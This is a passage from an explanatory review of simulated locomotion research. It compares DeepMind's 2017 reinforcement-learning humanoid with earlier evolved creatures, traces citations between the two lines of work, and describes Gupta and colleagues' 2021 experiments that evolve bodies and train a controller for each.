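The reward at every step made it easier to connect such actions with their results. Suppose the estimated future reward is 30 just before a hurdle. After the jump, the rewards collected during it and the new estimate of future reward add up to 36. That is 6 more than the first estimate, so training makes the actions in the jump more likely.

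Heess and colleagues compared their training method only with other gradient-based methods, and only on simpler tasks, so their study does not show that an evolutionary search would have failed on the same courses. The principle behind the training was familiar, but a fixed humanoid with 21 driven joints learned to react to varied obstacles, which is a considerable advance on the evolved walkers.

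### Similarity and documented influence

The 2017 paper's 31 references include no work by Sims and no research on evolutionary robotics, so the similarities are not evidence that the evolved creatures influenced it. The DeepMind researchers may have known the earlier work without citing it, or reached similar ideas through other fields.

The paper does credit earlier work in computer animation and curriculum learning, which trains a system on gradually harder examples. Michiel van de Panne, who searched random networks for gaits in 1993, co-wrote four of its references. One is a 2016 study in which two-dimensional characters learned to cross varied terrain by deep reinforcement learning. Heess and colleagues acknowledge this work but say that it built more structure into its solution than theirs did. Terrain perception was therefore new compared with the evolved walkers, but not new to simulated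 locomotion.

Links within evolutionary robotics are easier to trace. Jakobi says he based his network on Beer and Gallagher's, Hornby and colleagues cite Jakobi's eight-legged robot, and Bongard cites both Sims and Jakobi.

### Evolved bodies with learned controllers

In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) combined evolved bodies with the kind of learning that DeepMind used. They explicitly aimed to bring large-scale computation to evolutionary robotics. Evolution changed each creature's limbs and joints, and PPO trained a new neural network for every body. The researchers imposed left-right symmetry by allowing only mutations that preserved it.

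A run started with 576 bodies. The program repeatedly compared four creatures, copied the best one with a mutation, and trained the child. It then removed the oldest creature rather than the worst, which helped maintain variety. A run trained about 4,000 bodies for 5 million steps each, or 20 billion steps in total. This took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors, or up to about 18,400 processor-hours. That is almost 200 times as many as Sims's example used, and the processors were much faster.

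The creatures evolved in three environments, with three runs in each: flat ground, varied ground with hills, steps and rubble, and similar varied ground where they also had to push a box to a target. Some creatures on flat ground moved by repeatedly falling forward onto a single limb attached to the head, which caught the fall and pushed them onward. On varied ground, similar creatures often had two symmetrical limbs on the head, which made them more stable. The box-pushing creatures evolved pincer-like arms that reached forward.

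To compare the bodies, Gupta and colleagues took the ten best from each environment and trained new controllers for them on eight other tasks. Bodies from the box-pushing environment did better than those from flat ground on seven of the eight. Bodies from varied ground without a box did better than those from flat ground on five of the six tasks that tested agility or stability, but about the same on the two that involved moving an object. The differences were larger when the controllers were trained for only a fifth as long.

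Every controller started from scratch, so the better results came from the bodies. This result extends the finding about varied worlds from controllers to bodies, and is stronger evidence than the 2017 study's comparison of representative policies. However, the ten bodies in each group came from only three evolutionary runs and may have been closely related. The box-pushing environment differed in task as well as ground, so comparing flat and varied ground without a box isolates the effect of terrain more clearly.

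Gupta and colleagues also reported that evolution quickly selected bodies that learned faster. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* (2023) measured a related quantity, how much a robot's performance improves through learning. This gain grew over the generations even when bodies did not evolve and each child received a random body and inherited only its controller, although it grew more slowly than with evolved bodies.

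In 2026, Song and colleagues reported results that cast doubt on Gupta and colleagues' finding about learning speed, but they did not directly test the advantage of bodies evolved on varied terrain. Such a test would require repeating the eight-task comparison with bodies that had all trained long enough to reach their potential before selection.
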